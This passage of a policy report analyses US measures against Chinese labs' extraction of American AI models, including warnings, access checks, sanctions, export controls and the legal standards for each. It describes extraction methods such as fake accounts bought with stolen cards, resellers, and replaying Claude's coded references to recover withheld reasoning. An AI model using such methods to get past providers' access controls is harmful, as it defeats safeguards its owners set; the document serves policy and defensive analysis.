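The best example of acting early is from March 1974. After a study led by Weiss, President Nixon barred sales of the largest computers to communist countries and moderately raised the power limit for other machines. Weiss did not yet know about the KGB's programme, but it was enough to know that the Soviet Union was short of computers and that the largest ones were used for nuclear weapons calculations and codebreaking. The decision would have been sound even if the espionage had turned out to be trivial. Prosecuting people who open accounts with stolen credit cards is likewise justified however much the student models learned.

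After the 1974 ban, the KGB also had to steal what Soviet engineers could no longer buy. The chip controls have probably made extraction more attractive in the same way. A government that imposes such controls should watch from the start for attempts to gain the same capabilities by other means.

The missile gap supports spending early on gathering evidence. Eisenhower approved the Corona satellites in February 1958, six months after the Soviet missile test, and they did far more to end the false alarm than three years of argument among the agencies. The weapons programmes that began in the same period were much harder to reverse than an intelligence estimate.

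The strongest warning about breadth comes from the satellite case. The law of 1998 also required the government to monitor launches in certain foreign countries, at the manufacturers' expense. The 2012 review found that after engineers in Russia had moved a satellite from a table to the rocket, the government still had to monitor the table and the manufacturer still had to guard it. Yet the law did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket. A measure against extraction could go wrong in the same way if it restricted all use of Chinese models but did nothing about the resellers.

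Nvidia soon adapted to the chip controls by modifying its chips, and the Commerce Department took a year to respond. Labs that extract answers can adapt much faster. MiniMax, for example, switched to a new Claude model within a day. Officials therefore need the power to amend a measure quickly.

Officials who impose a control also need the power to end it. The 1998 law took away the president's authority to move satellites off the munitions list, so even an administration that thought the controls useless had to keep them until Congress acted. Congress restored the authority in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls*, most of the new rules took effect on 10 November 2014, more than 15 years after the original change. The government kept the ban on sales to China, which shows that it can withdraw the costly part of a control and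 keep the part aimed at the rival.

A restriction may stay in place even when the law provides a way to lift it. In the 1980s, the law required the Commerce Department to drop export controls on products that the Soviet bloc could easily buy elsewhere. The National Academies panel found that in four years the responsible office had completed 20 assessments and supported lifting controls in only three. The law set no deadline for the assessments, and the Defense Department had acquired an effective veto that Congress had never given it.

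## Choosing between warnings, access restrictions, sanctions and export controls

Measures that are easy to reverse need less evidence, so a government that is unsure should start with them. It can share warnings about fake accounts immediately and leave freezing a company's property until last. By early December 2026, the US government had tried the easily reversed measures and threatened the ones that are harder to reverse. It had also adopted a large export control, but did not present it as a response to extraction.

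### Sharing warnings

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments: to tell US AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last could lead to a penalty, and the government committed only to exploring options. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

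Shared warnings help because each company sees only its own traffic. Suppose Google notices 300 accounts that pay with stolen cards from the same batch and ask near-identical questions. Google can close them, but it can't see that the same people run 500 more accounts at OpenAI. If Google passes on the card details and the prompt patterns, OpenAI can search its own records for them. Either company can act without knowing how much the student model learned, because it has good reason to close any account opened with a stolen card.

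Companies hesitate to coordinate because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have coordinated to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they all belong. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an April report by Bloomberg that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the existing guidance allowed. A court would probably accept a narrow exchange of security data after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. But company lawyers have to make that judgement case by case, and cautious lawyers slow the process.

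The government has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", and Congress turned that position into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation. IAPS lists data privacy as another obstacle and points out that H.R. 8283, the House bill on extraction, resolves neither the antitrust problem nor the privacy one. The bill also does not expressly let the Commerce Department pass companies' reports to other agencies, according to IAPS.

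If the few companies that sell the strongest models jointly decide whom to refuse, a wrongly flagged customer has nowhere else to buy one. The companies can reduce that risk by sharing evidence but letting each decide about its own accounts.

Warnings also have to reach companies quickly. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory four and a half months after NSTM-4. The agencies may well have briefed companies privately before that. A June presidential memorandum told the defence secretary and the NSA's director to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026). *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) calls the April commitments reasonable but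 compares them to the ineffective measures Washington used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

### Restricting access to the models

Companies can restrict access to their models without waiting for the government, by checking customers' identities, blocking regions or particular organisations, or keeping their strongest models off the open market. Anthropic has banned accounts, blocked the internet addresses of specific organisations and made Claude summarise its reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

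Identity checks raise the price of a fake account, but Toner warned the Senate in April that such defences can also flag legitimate users. The problem is worse than the error rate of a good check suggests, because honest customers vastly outnumber extractors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million accounts and extractors control 5,000 of them. A check that catches 90 per cent of the extractors' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces these totals:

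extractors' accounts flagged: 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500

honest accounts flagged: 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950

About two in three flagged accounts belong to honest customers. A company can ask for more proof before it closes an account, and it can restore a wrongly closed one in a day, but a start-up whose product runs on Claude could lose customers during that day. Researchers who test models in bulk are also likely to be flagged.

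Withholding a model from the general public, as Anthropic has done with Mythos Preview, leaves extractors almost no way to query it. It also keeps the model from most people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A company can justify an identity check with its own fraud records, but to justify withholding a model from the public, it needs some reason to think extraction would do serious harm.

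Access restrictions fail when extractors find another source. A company's checks on its own users cannot stop a lab from buying records of other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. A company that tightens its defences alone may send extractors to a competitor. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, one of the labs that Anthropic had accused. Companies have the most reason to share warnings when they are also tightening access, because each one's defences then push traffic towards the others.

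### Diplomatic pressure

The State Department sent its April cable the day after NSTM-4. It also delivered a formal protest (a demarche) to Beijing. Uren reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

The July talks in Chengdu went slightly better because Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to Khaleej Times. The focus on intellectual property is awkward for Washington because American law has not settled whether anyone owns a model's answers. The two governments might agree more easily on fraud. Stolen cards, false identities and customers' private questions sent abroad without their knowledge are hard for either government to defend, and Beijing could act against them without accepting the American view of distillation.

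Diplomatic protests need good evidence about who did what, but much less evidence about how much the labs gained. They can also be used in places where American law works poorly. Just Security argues that breaking up reseller networks outside China will require help from the countries where they operate. It also recommends telling Beijing directly what the consequences of continued extraction would be.

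The pressure may have affected the labs. The questions some Chinese developers asked their industry regulator suggest they think Beijing might set limits. They may also have been reacting to the threat of sanctions or to losing accounts.

If the evidence proves wrong, a private protest does little damage, but a public accusation is harder to take back, and the countries that received the cable may trust the next one less. The more common failure is that talks delay other measures, because presidents meet often enough that there is nearly always an upcoming summit to protect. Uren suspected that NSTM-4 left out chip controls because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in May. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid blacklisting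 Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions.

### Entity List designations

Being on the Entity List would matter more to a lab that wants chips now than it did a year ago. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would deny licences for certain chips to China and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Just Security argues that a listing with a presumption of denial would override case-by-case review for listed labs.

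Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such listings in a post on X on 23 July 2026 and wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

The list has had little to do with extraction, both before and after that threat. In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, according to The Straits Times, but the department did not publish the additions. Officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting the Chinese military and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies. As of June 2026, the department had made no additions since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade.

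The pause ended on 23 November, when the department moved to list seven companies in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that one was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS's stated reason was a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips, not extraction, although Anthropic had attributed the largest known extraction campaign to Alibaba. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted any chips. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that BIS detailed no specific violation by Apex. As of early December, the department appears to have listed no lab for extraction.

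BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic still caught the company extracting on a large scale in the summer of 2026. The listing restricted what American suppliers could send Zhipu, but it didn't stop Zhipu from querying Claude through fake accounts. Because BIS had listed it for something else, Zhipu also had no reason to expect that it would be taken off the list if it stopped extracting. A single company proves little, but this case counts against expecting a listing to end extraction.

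Just Security names two other ways around a listing. Listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, according to the risk intelligence firm Kharon, and labs can rent chips in foreign data centres. A BIS rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one would have covered these subsidiaries, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

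Listings burden American companies too. In March, Just Security expected little immediate disruption, but after industry groups objected to H.R. 8283, it acknowledged that cloud providers and model platforms would have to do real work to screen their customers. Mistaken listings can also harm small companies with little means of defending themselves. MSFusion, one of the seven companies listed in November, had published a statement a week earlier denying any ownership link with Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the chip investigation.

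### Blocking sanctions and H.R. 8283

Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property under U.S. jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with the company. The president can impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after declaring a national emergency. A proposal in Just Security would reach them in stages. The Commerce Department would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A new executive order would then bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and allow sanctions on resellers and on individual executives and engineers who took part. The president would block the labs themselves only if they continued. At each stage, the government would state what a lab had to do to get relief, such as dismantling its fake accounts.

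CNAS would begin with the resellers, which seems a better order for a government that is unsure whether capabilities were transferred. Resellers sell access, so evidence that one ran thousands of false accounts is enough to act on. Sanctions on a lab make sense only if the lab learned something important.

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would write a similar process into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, but Congress has not enacted it. The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), sets these steps:

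1. Within 180 days, the government determines who has carried out "model extraction attacks" and who supplies the fraudulent accounts. It also assesses the economic and security consequences of the attacks.
2. The government publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and keeps it up to date.
3. Within 210 days, the committee that decides on the Entity List votes on whether to add the attackers and companies at least half owned by them.
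4. The president may block the attackers' property but does not have to.

The vote would cover only attacks after the initial assessment. A lab that stopped when the government named it would therefore avoid the vote, although the president could still sanction it for earlier campaigns. This effectively gives labs one warning before a vote, which is sensible when nobody has measured their gains.

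The definition of an attack is much less careful. It covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the extractor got around access controls, used false credentials, or merely broke terms of service that forbid such training. It sets no minimum scale. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular skills, or the use of coordinated accounts. An "entity of concern" need not be connected to China or Russia, because the term also covers any foreign person who carries out an attack. The literal wording would include a German university that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand GPT answers in breach of OpenAI's terms. Officials would be unlikely to sanction the university, but its lawyers would still have to consider the risk.

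IAPS wants the bill to go further by requiring annual reports for at least five years instead of three, barring federal agencies from using the attackers' models, and declaring that extraction counts as trade secret theft, which would open another route to sanctions. The bar on federal use would impose little burden and would leave everyone else free to run Chinese models. Whether extraction is trade secret theft is still an open legal question, and the declaration would treat it as settled.

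Blocking sanctions could do a lot of unintended damage. Just Security warns that they would affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. A firm that downloaded Qwen last year has a copy on its own computers and may owe Alibaba nothing, yet it would need to know whether updating that copy counted as a forbidden transaction. The Treasury can issue general licences that permit such uses and give firms time to wind down contracts, but it would have to write them before announcing the sanctions.

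### Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Chip controls reach further than sanctions because they apply to whole countries. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with a years-old gap. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the resulting surge in chip imports into Southeast Asia.

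The National Law Review (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

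DeepSeek's technical report on V3 can be used to estimate what a lab could still do below the limit. It lists about 2.8 million chip-hours of training on the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100. If that disputed figure is right, 750 chips could train a model like V3, from the end of 2024, in about 3,700 hours, or five months. A current flagship needs far more computing power, but fine-tuning on extracted answers needs so much less that a lab could do that without approaching the limit.

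The limit covers computing power in a single data centre or in several that share work as a unified whole. A lab could in principle rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run separate experiments or have models write and grade training data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is lawful, and it is one way the market may adjust.

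#### Why chip controls need no estimate of extraction

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip limits through data centres in third countries, and did not mention extraction in its announcement. The argument for the rule is that computing power helps build models with military uses, which would be true even if nobody had distilled Claude.

A little arithmetic makes the same point. If a lab has computing power *C* and extracted answers make it go *s* times further, the lab's effective computing power is:

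effective computing power = C × s

Halving *C* halves the result for any value of *s*. At the tenfold yearly growth assumed in estimating the months of lead, this puts the lab about 3.6 months further behind, whether extraction gives it no benefit or triples what its chips can achieve.

Extraction still affects how far the controls can set a lab back overall. A lab that loses two-thirds of its chips but triples the value of the rest through extraction has the same total value as before. The controls may also increase *s*, since labs with fewer chips have more reason to extract. A government can therefore justify chip controls without an estimate of extraction, but needs one to predict how capable the labs will be.

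#### Whom the rule hurts

The rule treats all Chinese companies alike. ByteDance, which reportedly decided not to distil other firms' models, faces the same limit as Alibaba. The rule does exempt computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. Its effect on each accused lab depends on how the lab gets its chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, some of which combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. DeepSeek could therefore extract as much as Moonshot and be less affected by the rule.

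The rule also burdens partner countries that have not been accused of extraction. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, and that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

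BIS can amend the rule and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's legal basis is less secure than its purpose. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules.

#### The bills in the defence act

Congress may soon make export controls harder to change. Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

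| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, after talks with allies, and require permission to service restricted tools already there |

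H.R. 8283 is not one of the three, although Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might add it. The chip measures would be expensive for a few companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year.

Unlike the 1998 satellite law, the AI Overwatch Act has an 18-month period that sets a date by which someone may have to review the ban. Chip tracking is also useful however the dispute over extraction turns out, because it gives officials evidence about smuggling where they would otherwise have to guess.

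### Harm to open models and research

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert supports stopping Chinese labs from breaking into hidden reasoning. Lambert's main objection is that the phrase "distillation attack" will taint a technique that most of the industry uses. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Lambert would call the misconduct jailbreaking or abuse, which describes what the labs did wrong.

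The difficulty gets worse when several models come between the teacher and the student. A developer might use GPT to write examples for a small program that turns scanned pages into text, use that program to prepare a huge dataset, and train a new model on it. It is far from clear whether the new model was distilled from GPT, and anyone writing a rule against distillation would have to decide.

Lambert does not expect Congress to ban open models outright, but worries that new rules will create enough legal uncertainty to drive small contributors away, and that American researchers will lose Chinese models they cannot immediately replace. Lambert thinks building replacements and getting people to use them would take at least six months, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed systems.

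This objection is strong against broad measures but weak against narrow ones. Closing an account opened with a stolen card does not affect Olmo. A listing would restrict what the lab can buy but would not by itself forbid anyone to download its models. Blocking sanctions could affect people who download them, and the definition in H.R. 8283 could cover foreign academics. Congress could address much of the objection by limiting that definition to covert campaigns above a stated scale.

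### Whether the measures would deter anyone

Uren thinks Chinese labs will be fully committed to overcoming whatever Washington does, because AI matters so much to them. Lambert also expects them to continue after a ban. Wildeford and Bearman, like Just Security, think the labs carry on because they risk almost nothing, so real penalties would change their behaviour.

A lab that weighs its interests will stop extraction if it expects to lose more from a penalty than it gains. If extraction saves a lab $100 million and a listing would cost it $500 million, the threat works only if the lab thinks the chance of being listed is above 20 per cent. A lab that knows US agencies approved listing DeepSeek, but that it was still unlisted a year later, would probably put the chance lower. Publishing one well-documented listing for extraction, with clear terms for removal, might raise that estimate more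 than threatening a larger penalty.

Threatening to list Zhipu has no effect because it is already on the list. Any further pressure would have to come from blocking sanctions, action against its resellers or an offer to take it off the list.

Another objection is that deterrence could strengthen America's competitors in the long run. Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that labs which depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. On this view, stopping them from distilling may give America a short-term lead but stronger competitors later. ByteDance's experience is consistent with the short-term claim, since its founder reportedly admitted that giving up distillation had set the company back. Nobody has evidence for the long-term claim. Labs can distil and do original research at the same time, as DeepSeek's work on attention shows, so the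 argument is a reason not to count on a permanent lead rather than a good reason to tolerate fraud.

### Chinese countermeasures

China's commerce ministry has repeatedly threatened countermeasures, but American AI labs sell little in China, so Beijing has few ways to punish them directly. The more serious danger, according to Just Security, is that China will restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reports that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The country therefore could not withstand such restrictions for long, and a dispute about AI models would end up hurting defence and car companies.

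On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

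Nothing in the draft shows that Beijing wrote it as revenge for the accusations of extraction, but it would let the ministry retaliate later by delaying licences for models that American companies have come to depend on. Strict licensing would also slow the spread of capable models without safeguards, which is one of the main American worries about extraction, but the simplified procedure for open-source exports makes such a slowdown unlikely.

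### Allies and other governments

Other governments have acted on chips more than on extraction. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The November rule gives such countries a strong reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department has said it could respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations.

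Britain has contributed by measuring AI capabilities. IAPS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that the British government put the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier. Governments can use such tests to identify which Chinese models have dangerous skills and therefore deserve attention first, though the tests can't show which skills a model gained through extraction.

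No allied government appears to have sanctioned a lab for extraction. If only the United States acts, resellers can move to a country that doesn't object. The State Department's cable asked for concern, but specific requests would be more useful, such as closing a named reseller or sharing its payment records. The Match Act may strain relations with the same allies, since it directs officials to negotiate with them over chipmaking tools and then impose American controls abroad.

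### Matching measures to evidence

The public evidence already supports closing fraudulent accounts, sharing warnings, protesting to Beijing and acting against resellers. It supports listing a lab when officials can show that the lab deliberately sought dangerous skills, and Zhipu is the clearest public example. It does not yet support blocking sanctions for campaigns that mainly improved general ability, because a mistake would do a lot of damage and nobody knows what the labs gained. Chip controls belong in a separate row of the table because they depend on different evidence.

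| Evidence in hand | Measure it can justify | Main harm if the evidence is wrong | How easily officials or companies can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts, stolen cards or attempts to reveal hidden reasoning, with nobody identified | suspend accounts, tighten identity checks, share warnings | honest customers lose access | within hours or days |
| Traffic traced to a lab with moderate confidence, transfer unknown | protest privately, then name the lab | a damaged reputation and worse relations with Beijing | a private protest easily, a public accusation only in part |
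| Records showing that a reseller ran fake accounts | prosecute or sanction the reseller | its honest customers lose their service | within months |
| Strong attribution, and signs that the lab sought hacking skills or served military users | put the lab on the Entity List, with stated terms for removal | suppliers lose sales and the lab turns to Huawei | legally simple, but slow in practice |
| The same, and the lab continued after a specific warning | block the lab's property, with licences for existing users of its models | American firms lose products, and China may restrict rare earths | the order quickly, the broken contracts and lost trust much more slowly |
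| Advanced chips help Chinese developers build models with military uses, whatever they extracted | control chips and rented computing power | companies that never extracted anything and partner countries bear costs | by amending a rule, or by a new law if Congress has fixed the terms |

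## Meeting the legal standard of proof for each measure

Under American law, the standard of proof for acting against extraction depends on the measure, so the same facts can be enough for one measure and far too little for another. Anthropic can close a suspicious account under its contract with the customer. The Commerce Department needs "reasonable cause" to put a lab on the Entity List, and a prosecutor has to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

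The Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua faced both standards. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, arguing that its memory chips, probably made with American technology, threatened the survival of companies that supply the US military. Days later the Justice Department charged it with stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved the charges, but the acquittal did not remove it from the Entity List.

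The last column of the table is a judgement about the public evidence on extraction.

| Measure | What the government has to establish | Does the public evidence probably suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | "reasonable cause to believe" that the company acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | yes for most of the accused labs, most clearly Zhipu |
| Blocking sanctions under emergency powers | an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and that the company fits the president's order | yes, if a president issues an order |
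| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | the company knowingly receives Chinese state help and contributes to China's defence industry | no, because extraction shows neither |
| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | knowing and "significant" theft that is likely to cause a significant threat | doubtful, with the best case against Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Prosecution for computer fraud | intentional unauthorised access by a named defendant, beyond reasonable doubt | perhaps for some resellers, but not for lab employees |

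### Reasonable cause for an Entity List designation

Section 744.11 of BIS's export regulations sets the test for adding a foreign company to the Entity List. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The Supreme Court also used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which let police stop and search someone on less evidence than an arrest requires. Officials have to be able to name particular facts, but they probably don't have to show that their suspicion is more likely right than wrong.

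The regulation gives five examples of such activities: supporting terrorists, strengthening the armed forces of states that sponsor terrorism, harmful dealings in conventional weapons, obstructing American inspections of exported goods, and conduct that risks breaking the export rules. Extraction is not among them, but the list is illustrative, and in the Jinhua case the department used the test against a company it suspected of taking commercial technology. Just Security calls the threshold "relatively low" and says the public record appears to meet it.

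Officials would have to support two claims. The first is that the lab carried out the extraction. For Moonshot, they could cite the customers' questions that it forwarded to Claude. For DeepSeek, they could also cite a report from Microsoft researchers, who in 2024 saw people allegedly affiliated with the company taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service. The case against SenseTime is weaker, because Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought conversation records from data vendors, not that it ran fake accounts.

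The second claim is that the activity harms American interests. The test doesn't require officials to measure what the lab's models learned, so they could rely on the covert conduct alone. Their case would be stronger against a lab that sought dangerous skills, as Zhipu did. The case for listing DeepSeek rested on its military and intelligence support, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). Zhipu was also listed on military grounds, so a listing for extraction would be the first of its kind.

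According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies to add to the list and which to remove. It can add a company by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. A single department that still has doubts can therefore keep a company on the list after the others have concluded that the original suspicion was wrong.

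### What courts will and won't review

A company can normally ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency lacked adequate reasons or evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review. A listed company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. The textile maker Changji Esquel made the second argument after the department listed it in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the company was unlikely to win.

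Alibaba has said it will use all legal avenues against the listing of its subsidiary Apex, but these limits leave it with few. An industry analyst, Ma Jihua, complained to Global Times that American restrictions increasingly rest on presumed risks rather than proven violations. That is an accurate description of the legal test, since a "significant risk" is enough. Because courts review listings so little, the quality of the evidence behind a listing depends almost entirely on the officials who write it.

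Pentagon designations are different, because courts can review the evidence for them. The Pentagon may not do business with companies on its list of "Chinese military companies", and Just Security recommends adding the labs to that list. In January 2021, the department designated the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the law behind the list, which would have barred Americans from investing in the company. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation that March as "arbitrary and capricious" and was sceptical that Xiaomi threatened national security, according to The Verge Today's *Judge grants xiaomi injunction us restrictions*. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's work in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, which hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. It dropped the designation two months after the ruling.

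The Pentagon lost twice more in August 2026. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the department's designation of WuXi, a biotechnology company, to a scarlet letter that warns others to keep away. He found factual defects in all three of the department's reasons for it, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports. A week later the D.C. Circuit ruled on the drone maker DJI's designation. It accepted that substantial evidence showed certain Chinese government assistance to DJI, according to *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026). But it found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, Business Today's *China's DJI May Get Exemption From Pentagon Drone Ban List* (2026)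 reports. It sent that question back because the lower court had looked only at the unclassified record. DJI remains on the list for now.

Designating a lab as a Chinese military company would be a poor response to extraction. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, a Chinese military company is one that knowingly receives assistance from the Chinese government and contributes to the Chinese defence industrial base. Anthropic's account records establish neither. Moonshot probably had an army customer, but this does not show that Moonshot knew who the customer was or that the state had helped Moonshot. The Pentagon would have to rely on procurement documents and corporate ties, which it could do whether or not the lab had ever queried Claude. Alibaba is already contesting its designation. It won an injunction in October, but only against a rule affecting its lobbyists, according to The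 Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

These cases also show how careless evidence can undermine a measure that courts review. If the Pentagon justified a designation with the security agencies' misdated list of the models behind DeepSeek's R1 and V3, DeepSeek's lawyers would quickly find the error, and a judge might reject that justification. If BIS used the same list to justify an Entity List entry, a court would probably never examine it.

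### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy, if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad and the president declares a national emergency over it. Because a threat to the economy is enough, a president would not have to show that extraction is a strategic threat rather than a commercial one. The Act sets no standard of proof, and courts have been very reluctant to question a president's finding that an emergency exists.

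Once the president's order defines whom the Treasury may sanction, the Treasury has to show that a particular lab fits the definition. Unlike a company on the Entity List, a sanctioned company can challenge that finding as arbitrary and capricious. But judges defer heavily to the Treasury in these cases, and the Act lets the government show them classified evidence that the company never sees. If an order covered "covert, large-scale extraction through false accounts", the published evidence would probably be enough to designate Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek. A reseller that ran the accounts would be even easier to designate.

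An exemption in the Act may matter more than the standard of proof. The president may not use the Act to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. No court appears to have decided whether an open model's weights count as information. If they do, sanctions on Moonshot could stop Americans from paying it or hosting its services but not from downloading Kimi. Sanctions would then do least to limit the spread of published models, which is the harm that is hardest to reverse.

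### Whether extraction is trade-secret theft

Calling extraction theft would have much greater consequences. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, covers foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must have contributed materially to a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to result in one. The president must then impose at least five penalties from a list that includes blocking sanctions, or grant a waiver.

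Federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily obtain it by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The statute expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions.

In July 2026 Sokhansanj found that no form of intellectual property fitted distillation well. Copyright fails because an AI system can't be an author. Patents fail because a student model does not copy a patented method, and the labs had not alleged that it did. Trade-secret law was the closest, but a model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can see them. Sokhansanj thought the case "would be different" if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning, but said there was no evidence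 of this.

Anthropic supplied such evidence in September, but the techniques it described differ a good deal in law.

- Alibaba added an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer. An ordinary customer could ask for the same thing, so Sokhansanj's July argument still largely applies.
- DeepSeek and Moonshot replayed Claude's coded references to recover reasoning that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. No customer was supposed to see that text.
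- SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors. If they contained only ordinary answers, there was probably no secret in them. If they contained hidden reasoning, a court would ask whether SenseTime knew how the vendors had got it.

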